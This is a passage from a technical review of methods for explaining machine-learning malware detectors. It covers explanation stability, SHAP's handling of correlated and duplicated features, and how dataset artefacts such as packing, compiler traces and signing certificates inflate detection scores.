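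LIME's average stability of 0.353 seems to contradict the value of about 0.85 that Fan and colleagues found. They compared explanations across similar forests, whereas the lower figure comes from repeated runs on one network. One might expect repeated runs to agree more, since the classifier doesn't change. The number of features can't fully explain the gap, because LIME reached only 0.446 on the PDF classifier, which has just 135 features. The type of classifier and LIME's settings may both matter, so analysts should measure stability on the classifier they want to explain.

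Explanations can also differ because the networks do. The researchers trained three new networks to imitate the verdicts of the Android classifier that uses a table of features, then explained the original and the copies with LRP. On average, the copies shared about seven of their top ten features with the original. For the PDF classifier, the average was between five and six. LRP has no randomness, so these differences come from the networks, and an explanation of a copy is only a rough guide to the original.

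### Twenty altered copies of a graph

Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, tested whether explanations of a graph neural network stay consistent when a program's control-flow graph changes slightly. Their network correctly classified 94.74% of programs in a collection of 2,146 malicious and 510 benign files. They made 20 altered copies of each graph, removing a few random blocks from ten and a few random edges from the other ten. The number removed was 1% of the total plus the logarithm of the total, which is about 17 for 1,000 blocks if the logarithm is natural.

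The researchers kept only copies that still had the same verdict and a similar internal representation in the network. The published rule keeps copies whose cosine similarity to the original is below a threshold of 0.01 to 0.03. That would select very dissimilar copies, so they presumably mean cosine distance.

For each explainer, they measured how far the score fell when they removed the highlighted subgraph and when they kept only that subgraph. They measured consistency as the gap between the highest and lowest values across the copies. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and plain gradients performed best. Their results varied little when the highlighted subgraph was removed and somewhat more when only that subgraph was kept.

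This measures whether the explanations work equally well on every copy, not whether they highlight the same code. Suppose an explainer picks the encryption routine in one copy and the code that deletes backups in another, and removing either lowers the score by 0.4. The gap is zero, although the two explanations would lead an analyst to different conclusions. Comparing the highlighted blocks directly would reveal this problem. An explainer that always picked irrelevant blocks would also have a gap of about zero, since removing them would not affect the score, but the size of the drop would show that the blocks were irrelevant.

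The study also found that an explainer's results depend on how the researchers turn its scores into a subgraph. Taking the highest-scoring edges often produced disconnected fragments. When the researchers instead started from the highest-scoring edge and added only edges connected to it, the network's accuracy on GNNExplainer's subgraphs nearly doubled for most subgraph sizes, even though the edge scores were the same. Shokouhinejad and colleagues point out that the network was trained on connected graphs and may handle fragments badly.

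### Artefacts that nobody suspects

Even a stable and faithful explanation is of little use if the analyst doesn't recognise what it highlights. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in training data and made sure the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know what to look for: attributions, explanations in terms of human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples.

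All three were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also suggested that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, states that some explanations "may be effective" for this purpose. The paper proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explainer detect unknown artefacts.

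The argument applies only partly to malware. Many malware artefacts have a definite place in the file and a documented meaning. An analyst who sees attribution on the Rich header can look up what the header records, even without having suspected it. Features with readable names are even easier to interpret. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, the explanations of the PDF classifier included the number of boxes in US letter size, which has no obvious connection with malice. The researchers found features unrelated to security in all four systems they studied.

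But discovering artefacts through explanations doesn't show how many others the same explanations failed to reveal. Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer only if they plant an artefact themselves.

Other malware artefacts are more like the blurred background. If a network has learned that random-looking bytes suggest malware, its attributions may spread over the whole packed part of a file. Someone who expects a payload there could easily take this as evidence that the network has found it. The compiler trace QQSV is real machine code, so it would be just as easy to misread in a heatmap.

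Some artefacts are absences, such as a missing certificate or an unset checksum. These appear in the headers as zeros, so integrated gradients with a zero-filled baseline would give them zero attribution even if the classifier relied on them.

Explanation methods can also raise false alarms, so high attribution on a header isn't enough to show that the classifier relies on it. It is a reason to test this, for instance by changing the header.

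### Do the highlighted features match known behaviour?

Another kind of check compares an explanation with what is known about the malware. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, November 2026) describes a protocol for doing this automatically, meant for investigators who have to decide which of many suspicious files to examine first. Alharbi and Syed have not yet reported any results.

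The protocol takes the features with the highest attributions in a file and uses a written mapping to translate them into techniques from MITRE ATT&CK and a similar catalogue of malware behaviours. Two people build the mapping independently, and the study will report how well they agree. The reference techniques for each file come from capa results that are supplied with the dataset. The semantic consistency score for file $i$ is again a Dice coefficient:

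$$C_i = \frac{2\,|M_i \cap R_i|}{|M_i| + |R_i|}$$

Here $M_i$ is the set of techniques that the highlighted features map to, and $R_i$ is the reference set. If the features map to four techniques, the reference lists six, and three appear in both, the score is 6/10, or 0.6.

The score leaves out the many features that don't correspond to any behaviour, such as the size of a header. Suppose nine of a file's top ten features are header fields and the tenth is an imported encryption function. If that function maps to the only technique in the reference set, the file gets a perfect score of 1, even though most of the highlighted features may be artefacts. Alharbi and Syed plan to report how many features the mapping covers, and readers will need that figure to interpret a high score.

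They state that a high score indicates a plausible explanation but does not show that the verdict is correct. A low score is just as ambiguous. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) demonstrates this with a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. Wang and Wang changed the classifier's weights so that the top left pixel always had the highest attribution. The pixel added the same amount to every digit's score, so the classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51%.

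The classifier was linear, so its explanation was exact before and after the change. Yet the share of images in which the highest attribution fell on the digit dropped from 100% to zero. A semantic consistency score could similarly give a low mark to a malware explanation that accurately shows the classifier relies on a header.

Alharbi and Syed include several controls. One shuffles the mapping between features and techniques to show what score would arise by chance. Others replace the explanations with random attributions or with one ranking of features used for every file. The fixed ranking is particularly useful because common malware techniques occur in so many files that one list could match a large share of them. If it scores about as well as the real explanations, the explanations' agreement with known behaviour is no evidence that they describe individual verdicts.

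## Why can a correctly computed SHAP value still mislead?

A correctly computed SHAP value can mislead because it depends on how the software fills in features it treats as missing. One method of filling them in can credit a feature the classifier never uses, and another scores combinations of features that no real file has. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, September 2026) presents four proofs about these problems and experiments on three malware datasets. The proofs are sound, but the main experiment is a weaker test of them than it appears.

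### Filling in missing features

SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and they divide the difference between the file's score and the classifier's average score. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the expected score when the software knows only the features in the set $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

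$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the amount that feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders.

A classifier can't score a row with empty columns, so the software has to put something in them. Interventional SHAP uses values from other files, whatever the known columns contain. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the known ones. If it knows that a file has high entropy, it fills the other columns as they would be in high-entropy files. For a classifier $f$ and a file $x$, the two versions are

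$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the missing features. The two give the same result when the features are independent.

### Half the credit for an unused feature

Suppose half the files in a collection have high entropy and a flat byte histogram, meaning all byte values are about equally common. The other half have low entropy and an uneven histogram. A classifier uses only entropy and scores the first half 0.9 and the second half 0.1, so its average score is 0.5. A high-entropy file therefore scores 0.4 above the average, and its SHAP values divide that 0.4 between the two features.

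| Known features | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Histogram | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With interventional SHAP, the histogram adds nothing whether it comes first or second, so entropy gets the full 0.4. With conditional SHAP, the histogram adds 0.4 if it comes first, because a flat histogram implies high entropy, and nothing if it comes second. The average is 0.2, so the histogram and entropy each get half the credit, even though the model doesn't use the histogram.

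Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) gave a more abstract version of this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The example seems to break the Shapley rule that a player who never contributes gets nothing. Rozenfeld (2024) explains in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that there is no contradiction, because the rule applies to $v$ and not to the classifier. The histogram does change $v$, so the rule does not require its SHAP value to be zero.

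An unused feature can get credit without perfectly matching the one the model uses. Mohseni and colleagues prove that, with two features, conditional SHAP gives the unused one half of the change in expected score that comes from knowing its value. If only 80% of the files with a flat histogram had high entropy, their expected score would be 0.74, and the histogram would get half of 0.74 − 0.5, or 0.12.

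The credit can also change sign when the dataset changes. Suppose the same classifier, which uses only entropy, scores a signed file. In one collection, 80% of signed files are compressed installers with high entropy, so the signature gets +0.12. In another, 20% of signed files have high entropy, and the signature gets −0.12. An analyst would conclude from the first collection that the signature made the file look malicious and from the second that it made the file look harmless, even though the classifier doesn't use the signature in either case.

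Interventional SHAP values also depend on the background files, but only for features the classifier uses. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in the file and its average in the background. If a file's entropy lies between the averages of two backgrounds, the SHAP value for entropy is positive with one background and negative with the other.

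### Splitting credit among redundant features

Mohseni and colleagues extend the two-feature result to any number of redundant features. Suppose that $m$ features each reveal exactly the same fact, such as whether a file is packed, and the classifier uses just one of them. The proof is short:

1. Any one of the features reveals all the others, so $v_{\text{cond}}(S) = f(x)$ for every set $S$ that contains at least one of them.
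2. With no features known, $v_{\text{cond}}(\emptyset)$ is the average score, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
3. A feature therefore adds $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ if it comes first, and nothing otherwise.
4. Each feature comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so

$$\phi_j = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{m} \qquad \text{for every } j$$

If four such features share a credit of 0.4, each gets 0.1. The feature the classifier uses has lost three quarters of its credit, although neither the classifier nor the file has changed.

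The proof assumes that the classifier uses nothing else. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the split is less simple when a duplicated feature interacts with another one. Suppose a classifier scores a file 1 if it is packed and imports encryption functions, and 0 otherwise. Each property occurs in half the files, independently of the other, so the average score is 0.25. These are the conditional values for a file with both properties, calculated with the paper's formulas.

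| Feature | Without a copy | With a copy of the packing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption imports | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| Packing | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Copy of packing | | 0.167 |

The packing feature loses more than half its credit. Together, it and its copy get only 0.333, because some of the credit has moved to the encryption imports. The imports now look more important than packing only because the table records packing twice.

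### Mixtures that no real file shows

Interventional SHAP avoids all of these errors, but it has to score artificial rows that combine one file's known features with another file's values for the rest. Mohseni and colleagues prove that if groups of features depend on each other, these rows don't follow the distribution of real files. Some rows are impossible because, for example, a file's overall entropy can be calculated from its byte counts, so no file could have a packed program's entropy and a text editor's byte histogram. As with the damaged files in removal tests, the classifier's scores for such rows may mean little.

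The proof doesn't show how different the mixtures are from real files or how much they distort the attributions. If two groups depend on each other only weakly, most mixtures may look like real files. If the classifier ignores one of the groups, an impossible value in that group has no effect.

Sometimes, though, the mixtures alone determine which feature gets the credit. Suppose one classifier uses only entropy and another uses only the histogram. In the collection where high entropy and a flat histogram always occur together, their scores match on every real file. Interventional SHAP correctly credits entropy for the first classifier and the histogram for the second, but the difference comes entirely from scores for files that don't exist. A network that takes both features as input might score those mixtures arbitrarily, which would make its attributions partly arbitrary too.

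Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment that exploited this. Slack and others built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair.

### Dependence in three malware datasets

Mohseni and colleagues measured how strongly features depend on each other in EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, three public datasets of real Windows programs. They trained detectors with LightGBM and XGBoost, which both build many small decision trees and add up their outputs. All six detectors had an area under the ROC curve between 0.953 and 0.996.

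In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the feature groups for byte histograms, text strings and byte entropy were, on average, correlated with one another. The groups for headers and sections were less strongly correlated with them. This supports the claim that interventional SHAP often creates unrealistic mixtures of these features.

For EMBER-2024, Mohseni and colleagues used a different measure, interaction information, which records how much two groups reveal about the prediction together beyond what each reveals alone. The highest values, about 0.20 bits, were among headers, imports, signatures and data directories (a list in the optional header of where to find tables such as the imports). They take this as evidence that interventional SHAP would produce unrealistic mixtures, but independent features can also have high interaction information. Suppose a label is "malicious" when two fair coins land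 differently. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it, and every mixture of the two coins is still realistic.

These measurements show that some of the proofs' conditions hold in real data, but not how much credit conditional SHAP would give to features these detectors don't use, or how often the sign of a SHAP value would flip.

### The duplicate-feature test

Mohseni and colleagues tested the $1/m$ result only on EMBER-2018. They added exact copies of features and measured how much attribution the originals lost. With LightGBM and one copy of each of 20 features, the originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% the theorem predicts. The copies received 2.262.

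The researchers then increased the number of copies per group from 0 to 100.

| Learner | Mean loss | Median loss | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 44.6% | 44.3% | Settled between 40% and 50% |
| XGBoost | 37.9% | 28.9% | Erratic, with losses above 80% for some groups and occasional gains |

The close match with the theorem is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers almost certainly retrained the detectors after adding the copies. They describe the detectors as "held fixed", but they explain the LightGBM results by saying that additional copies enter few or no splits, and the XGBoost results by how XGBoost breaks ties between identical features. Splits are the tests inside a decision tree, and the learner chooses them during training, so a detector trained before the copies existed couldn't have any splits on them. "Held fixed" may mean only that the type of model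 and its settings stayed the same.

The theorem applies to copies that the classifier ignores. If the retrained trees test the original feature in some places and its copy in others, the classifier uses both, and SHAP correctly assigns credit to both. The model has then changed along with the explanation. Its unchanged accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a copy is exactly as useful as the original.

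The results with many copies also fit retraining better than they fit the theorem. With ten copies of one feature, conditional SHAP should cut the original's credit by 10/11, or 91%. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the original's loss of credit in LightGBM stayed near 50% because the trees used few of the extra copies. Under conditional SHAP that wouldn't matter, since an unused copy gets as much credit as the original.

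The paper doesn't specify which version of SHAP the researchers used for this test. A common choice for tree models is TreeSHAP, whose "path-dependent" version fills in missing features using the share of training files that went down each branch. Kumar and colleagues point out that this version isn't designed to credit features that the trees don't use. If the researchers used it, the credit given to the copies would be evidence of retraining. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) also shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional version of SHAP, even with very large datasets. It can rank features differently for two trees that give the same output for every input.

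A direct test would keep the trained detector, add copies of its feature columns, have the detector ignore the copies, and compute both conditional and interventional SHAP values. Conditional SHAP should give the copies half the credit and interventional SHAP should give them none.

SHAP rankings can mislead when duplicate features split an attribution between them. Suppose entropy has an attribution of 0.30 and the import table has 0.20. If the analyst adds a second entropy column and retrains the detector, each entropy column might get 0.15. The import table would then rank first, even though the detector would still rely more on entropy.

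### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that interventional and conditional SHAP suit different questions. Interventional SHAP is true to the model because it credits only features that the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because it accounts for the relations between features.

They tested the first claim by training a model to predict which borrowers would default on loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking gave some credit to features that the model didn't use, and changing those had no effect on the prediction.

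For the other claim, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that the responses depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. That is useful to a biologist who wants to know which genes matter, not how the particular model works.

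Janzing and colleagues reject the conditional version, as does Rozenfeld. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real object's properties from the numbers that a program receives. Those numbers cause the output, however the properties are related in the world, so measuring one number's effect means changing it while holding the others fixed. Rozenfeld adds that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. In the entropy example, it averages the results of two assumptions, that entropy determines the histogram and that the histogram determines entropy. He regards the unrealistic mixtures that interventional SHAP creates as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce. That may be optimistic for malware, where many features come from the same bytes.

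The defence of interventional SHAP also narrows Mohseni and colleagues' criticism, because three of their four results apply only to conditional SHAP. According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP, a widely used version that works with any model, is defined as conditional but in practice computes interventional values. The main concern for its users is therefore unrealistic mixtures.

Mohseni and colleagues also object, correctly, that SHAP describes a "coalition game" and not malicious behaviour, but an explanation of a classifier is supposed to describe the classifier.

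### Which question a reliance check asks

To check whether a classifier relies on signatures, an analyst needs a method that gives the signature column a value of zero if the classifier ignores it. Conditional SHAP could give an ignored signature column a nonzero value because signed files in the collection also tend to be unpacked. It could also make an artefact the classifier does use look minor by spreading its credit across related columns. Interventional SHAP is the better choice, provided the analyst checks that the result doesn't depend on unrealistic combinations of feature values.

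Even then, a value of zero doesn't prove that the classifier didn't use a feature. Suppose a classifier gives unsigned files a score of 0.7. It gives signed files 0.9 if they contain encryption code and 0.1 if they don't, perhaps because its training data included ransomware signed with stolen certificates. Signatures and encryption code each occur in half the files, independently, so every combination is realistic and both versions of SHAP agree.

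For a signed file with encryption code, adding the signature before the encryption code lowers the expected score from 0.6 to 0.5, and adding it after raises the expected score from 0.8 to 0.9. SHAP averages these two effects, so the signature's value is zero, even though the file would score 0.7 instead of 0.9 without it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

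SHAP also changes columns in a table, while an analyst usually cares about parts of a file. Removing the encryption routine from the invented ransomware would change its histogram, entropy and perhaps its strings at once. No single column's SHAP value predicts the combined effect, so measuring it requires removing the routine from the file and running the classifier again.

### What grouping features would solve

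Grouping related columns solves the problem of divided credit. *groupShapley* (2021) treats each group as a single player, so its members enter and leave together. In the example with a duplicated packing feature, treating both columns as one player restores the original values of 0.375 each for packing and encryption imports.

Adding up the separate values afterwards isn't always equivalent, as that example showed. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) found the same with a neural network. After the researchers added two redundant and two irrelevant features, summing the parts of the explanation didn't recover the original values. But they had to widen the network to accept the new features, so part of the difference may again come from a changed model.

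Grouping features also makes the calculation much smaller. Twenty features have 1,048,576 possible subsets, but five groups have only 32. Interventional SHAP also no longer combines one file's entropy with another file's histogram if those two features are in the same group.

Treating each group of features as one player still mixes values between groups, so the choice of groups matters. Mohseni and colleagues measured correlations between the standard groups, such as strings and histograms, so using those groups as players would leave the dependence between them in place. An analyst could merge histograms, strings and entropy into one group, but the strings may include both a ransom note and the name of a compiler. The analyst couldn't tell from a high value for the merged group which of them the classifier had used.

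## How can dataset artefacts be exposed?

Analysts expose artefacts by retraining the classifier on a different mix of files, or by testing it on files where the suspected artefact no longer correlates with the label. A faithful explanation of the classifier's verdicts can't replace these experiments, because it describes only what one classifier used on one dataset. It may correctly identify a run of bytes that determined the verdicts, but it can't show whether those bytes separate malware from benign software in other datasets, or what the classifier would have learned if they hadn't done so in this one.

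### Packed malware and unpacked benign files

Packing is a good first test because analysts can vary it without changing what a program does. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, trained a random forest on 3,956 unpacked benign programs and 3,956 packed malicious ones. On new files of the same two kinds, the classifier wrongly flagged 2.64% of the benign files and missed 3.82% of the malware. It also wrongly flagged 23.40% of 12,647 packed benign files, a kind absent from its training data.

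The jump from 2.64% to 23.40% is strong evidence that packing, or something that goes with it, made the forest mistake benign programs for malicious ones. The forest still classified more than three quarters of the packed benign files correctly, so it had not simply learned to treat every packed file as malicious. One reason may be that developers and criminals tend to use different packers. When the researchers packed programs from both classes with the same nine packers, a forest trained without packed benign files flagged 99.76% of the packed benign test files as malicious.

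Training on packed benign files brought that rate down to 16.03%. But in the collection of files found in the wild, replacing all the unpacked benign training files with packed ones raised the false alarm rate on unpacked files from 3.18% to 16.24%.

Packing can also distort the labels. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. More than ten products flagged 564 of them. Many malware datasets take their labels from such scans. If harmless packed programs enter a dataset as malware, a classifier that detects packing will score well, and no test that uses the same labels can reveal the error.

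### Six mixes of packed and unpacked files

Mohammed and Zhang built six training mixes from the files Aghakhani's team had collected in the wild. Each mix had about 8,792 files, half of them packed malware, and only the benign half differed between mixes.

| Mix | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Typical leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | Compiler trace QQSV |
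| 2 | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 3 | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 4 | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 5 | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 6 | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |

For each mix, the researchers drew five samples and trained a classifier on each. They used TabNet, a neural network for tables that selects a few columns at each step, and every classifier was at least 90% accurate. TRUSTEE then built a surrogate tree for each network and gave each feature in the tree an importance score, with the scores for each tree adding up to 1. With the help of security experts, the researchers found the highest-scoring features in actual files, read the bytes around them, and counted how many files of each kind contained them.

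In the first mix, QQSV ranked first in four runs, with importance scores between 0.43 and 0.53. The files that contained it also had a Rich header, which fits the conclusion that QQSV comes from Microsoft's compiler.

Once a fifth of the benign files were packed, fragments of signing certificates became the leading features, and they remained so. In one run on the third mix, the leading six-byte fragment occurred in 61% of the unpacked benign files, 67% of the packed benign files and 4% of the malware. This helps explain why the certificate fragments kept their lead, since changing the proportion of packed files could hardly make a fragment less useful for identifying benign files when it was about equally common in packed and unpacked ones.

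Rebalancing removed one artefact but moved another, the certificates, up the feature rankings. Balancing signed and unsigned files as well might make certificates less predictive, but other possible artefacts, such as pieces of version information and installer text, already appeared further down the rankings. Balancing one property at a time does not guarantee that the next leading feature will be malicious code.

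The researchers repeated the experiment with XGBoost. Certificate fragments ranked first in all 20 runs in the last four mixes. Results varied more in the second mix, where QQSV, " Code " and "oratio" (presumably from "Corporation") each ranked first in one run. These results support the view that the reliance comes from the data rather than from one type of classifier.

The first mix adds nothing to that support. The top five features published for XGBoost and TabNet are identical, as are their importance scores to three decimal places. This looks like a copying error, because two such different learners are very unlikely to produce the same five scores.

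### What the six mixes leave open

None of the mixes contained unpacked malware. Aghakhani's team had discarded the 5,752 malicious files that their tools classed as unpacked, because their experiments didn't need unpacked malware. Most of these files were probably packed, since the team read 20 of them and found unpacking code in 18. Leaving them out was reasonable for a study of packing, but it limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the remaining files. A static classifier can't read a packed payload's instructions, so Mohammed and Zhang's classifiers had little malicious code to find. Their results show that the classifiers used artefacts when the payload was hidden. To test whether the same classifiers would ignore a readable payload, researchers would need unpacked malware and unpacked benign programs built with the same compilers.

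The table format also restricted what the classifiers could learn. Most columns record whether a file contains a certain import, string or byte sequence, and Aghakhani's team had chosen the byte sequences for how well they separated the classes. A network that reads whole functions might behave differently.

Mohammed and Zhang estimate that at most 10% to 15% of the important features reflected malicious behaviour. That estimate seems generous, because they count as behaviour short instruction sequences that could occur in almost any program, such as "jmp, mov, push, push". In the fifth mix, that sequence was more than twice as common in benign files as in malware.

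The five runs were not fully independent. The collection has only 4,396 unpacked benign files, so every run of the first mix used all of them. QQSV's count in benign files is therefore 3,018 in every run where it appears. Its repeated success shows that the result doesn't depend on which malware was drawn, but doesn't show whether it would hold for other benign software.

The biggest gap is that the paper doesn't report the fidelity of its surrogate trees, meaning how often their verdicts matched the classifier's. A rule that called a file benign whenever it contained QQSV would have been right on 7,075 of the 8,792 files in the first run, or 80.5%. TabNet was right on at least 90%, so it must have disagreed with this rule on at least 9.5% of the files. The trees also used other features and probably matched TabNet more often than this rule would, but we can't tell by how much.

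The problem is more serious in a follow-up on EMBER, where Mohammed and Zhang applied TRUSTEE to XGBoost in three runs. In one run, a single byte-entropy feature had an importance of 1. In another, it was the import of GetDC, a Windows function used for drawing on the screen. In the third, a feature based on web addresses had an importance of 0.77. They conclude that the classifier depends almost entirely on one feature at a time.

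An importance of 1 means that the *tree* used no other feature. The classifier had 500 trees, each up to eight tests deep, and was more than 95% accurate. It seems very unlikely that importing GetDC could separate malware from benign software that well. More likely, the tree imitated the classifier poorly, and a figure for its fidelity to the classifier would help to settle this.

Another test needs no tree. An analyst could run the classifiers from the first mix on packed benign files and count the false alarms, as Aghakhani's team did with their random forest. A classifier that treats a missing QQSV as decisive should flag nearly every packed benign file that lacks the string and few of those that still contain it.

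### Can a very simple rule do as well?

Another way to expose artefacts is to test a deliberately crude classifier. If it can almost separate the classes using one or two harmless properties, a high score on that dataset is not evidence that a more complex classifier has learned anything about malicious behaviour.

In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2025) counted how often each type of machine instruction occurred in Linux programs for ARM processors. The malware came from two public collections and the benign files from the software archives of Debian, a Linux distribution. The frequency of a single instruction separated malware from benign files with a balanced accuracy of 78%, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Using the frequencies of three instructions raised the balanced accuracy to 99%.

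Three instruction counts can't show what a program does to its victim. They could easily reflect compilers and build settings, especially since one organisation distributes all the benign programs. Sanna and colleagues blame the problem on datasets that are less diverse than those for Windows and Android.

The result also holds outside Linux. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, compared simple and complex models on eleven malware datasets. Their simplest model, One-Rule, bases every verdict on one feature. The gap between simple and complex models was only 5.6 percentage points, although the best scores were above 99%. They found that a few features dominated, apparently because some feature values vary little within academic datasets.

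In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) built a naive Android malware classifier that uses only the names of the packages into which developers organise an app's code, such as "App.OrderBuzz", and not the code itself. Its F1 score averaged about five points below that of DREBIN, the best of six published detectors they tested, and it beat all six in one test period.

A developer can rename a package without changing what the code does, though the name may still be informative if it identifies a malicious library that many apps share. If a detector only slightly outperforms a classifier that uses package names alone, the small gain is not evidence that the detector's more elaborate features add much.

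In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found similar shortcuts in file headers. In a collection of Linux files, 61% of the benign programs but only 0.85% of the malware were position-independent, meaning the system can load them at any memory address. Labelling all such programs benign and all others malicious would give a balanced accuracy of 80%. On macOS, the shortcut was the universal format, which packs versions for several processor types into one file. A classifier that used headers had an area under the ROC curve of 0.999 in validation. When the malware was no longer in the universal format, the area fell to 0.54, barely better than chance.

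A simple rule that classifies the samples accurately proves only that a shortcut exists. The complex classifier may rely on the same shortcut, a different one, or some real malicious code. The macOS result is stronger evidence of reliance on a shortcut than the Linux percentages, because the classifier failed when the shortcut stopped working.

### Holding out a compiler or packer

Analysts can force such a failure by leaving one kind of file out of the training data. Canale did this with 184,103 Windows files. When the benign test files came from familiar build tools, MalConv detected 99.92% of the malware, with false alarms on 0.1% of benign files. Even byte frequencies alone gave an area under the curve of 0.990, which suggests the task was too easy.

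Canale then held out benign programs built with Microsoft's compiler, including PowerShell and parts of Python. At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv's false alarm rate rose from 0.09% on familiar tools to 29.9% on unfamiliar ones. It gave 18% of the held-out benign files a score above 0.999. Any threshold high enough to keep the false alarm rate at or below 1% therefore missed all the malware.

The area under the curve was still 0.958, so an analyst who looked only at that figure might have thought the classifier was working well. A version of MalConv that reads whole files did no better, at 0.947, so cutting off long files wasn't the cause. A tree-based model that used structural features kept an area of 0.9996. Structural features are therefore not always more fragile than features learned from raw bytes, although this test held out only one set of tools.

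Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on programs packed with eight of their nine packers and tested it on programs packed with the ninth, holding out each packer in turn. For six of the held-out packers, the F1 score was between 0.90 and 0.95. For the other three, the false alarm rate was 43.65% (tElock), 47.49% (PECompact) and 83.06% (kkrunchy).

The test was, if anything, too easy, because the team had packed the same programs with several packers, so a program in the test could have a differently packed copy in the training data. In a harder test, they trained the forest on files packed with all nine packers and tested it on packed files found in the wild. It missed 41.84% of the malware.

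### Later files and other sources

Testing on newer files is a common check, and it reveals some artefacts. Tegegn and Rubin divided 13 years of Android apps into overlapping four-year periods, then trained six detectors on the first two years of each period and tested them on the next two. For apps from Google Play, the detectors' average F1 score ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% across periods.

They also ran the tests with malware from VirusShare, a malware repository, and took benign apps from the same source as before.

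| Average over all periods | Malware from Google Play | Malware from VirusShare |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benign apps | 17.3 MB | 17.5 MB |
| Size of malicious apps | 14.3 MB | 7.3 MB |
| Average precision using size alone | 51.6% | 72.3% |
| Malware detected in first test year | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Malware detected in second test year | 67.4% | 83.8% |

Average precision measures how well a single number, such as file size, ranks malware above benign apps. A random ranking would score about 50% here. File size was almost useless when both classes came from Google Play, but fairly informative when they came from different places.

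The detectors also seemed to decline much less on the VirusShare malware, losing 2.2 points in the second year instead of 12.9. Tegegn and Rubin attribute this to the difference between the sources, because that difference stayed the same while the malware changed. If they are right, the artefact made the detectors look more durable. A test on later files exposes only artefacts that change with time.

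Overall scores can also hide how a classifier's performance changes over time. Canale trained a tree-based classifier on three months of BODMAS and tested it on the next eleven. The area under the curve never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to give false alarms on 0.1% of benign files gave them on 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The monthly share of malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18%. The classifier detected 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from families in the training data.

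Some classifiers still perform well when the sources of both malware and benign programs change. Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on malware from BODMAS and benign programs from Chocolatey, a tool for installing Windows software, then tested them on 804 malicious files from MalwareBazaar and 804 benign ones from a collection of portable freeware. Static features in a table still performed well, and in most situations they outperformed graph-based features.

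This is evidence against the idea that such classifiers always fail outside their own dataset, but it doesn't rule out an artefact common to both pairs of sources. For example, if the benign files in both pairs were signed more often than the malware, a classifier that relied on digital signatures would still pass. Publishing the share of signed, packed and Microsoft-compiled files in each class would let readers check for this.

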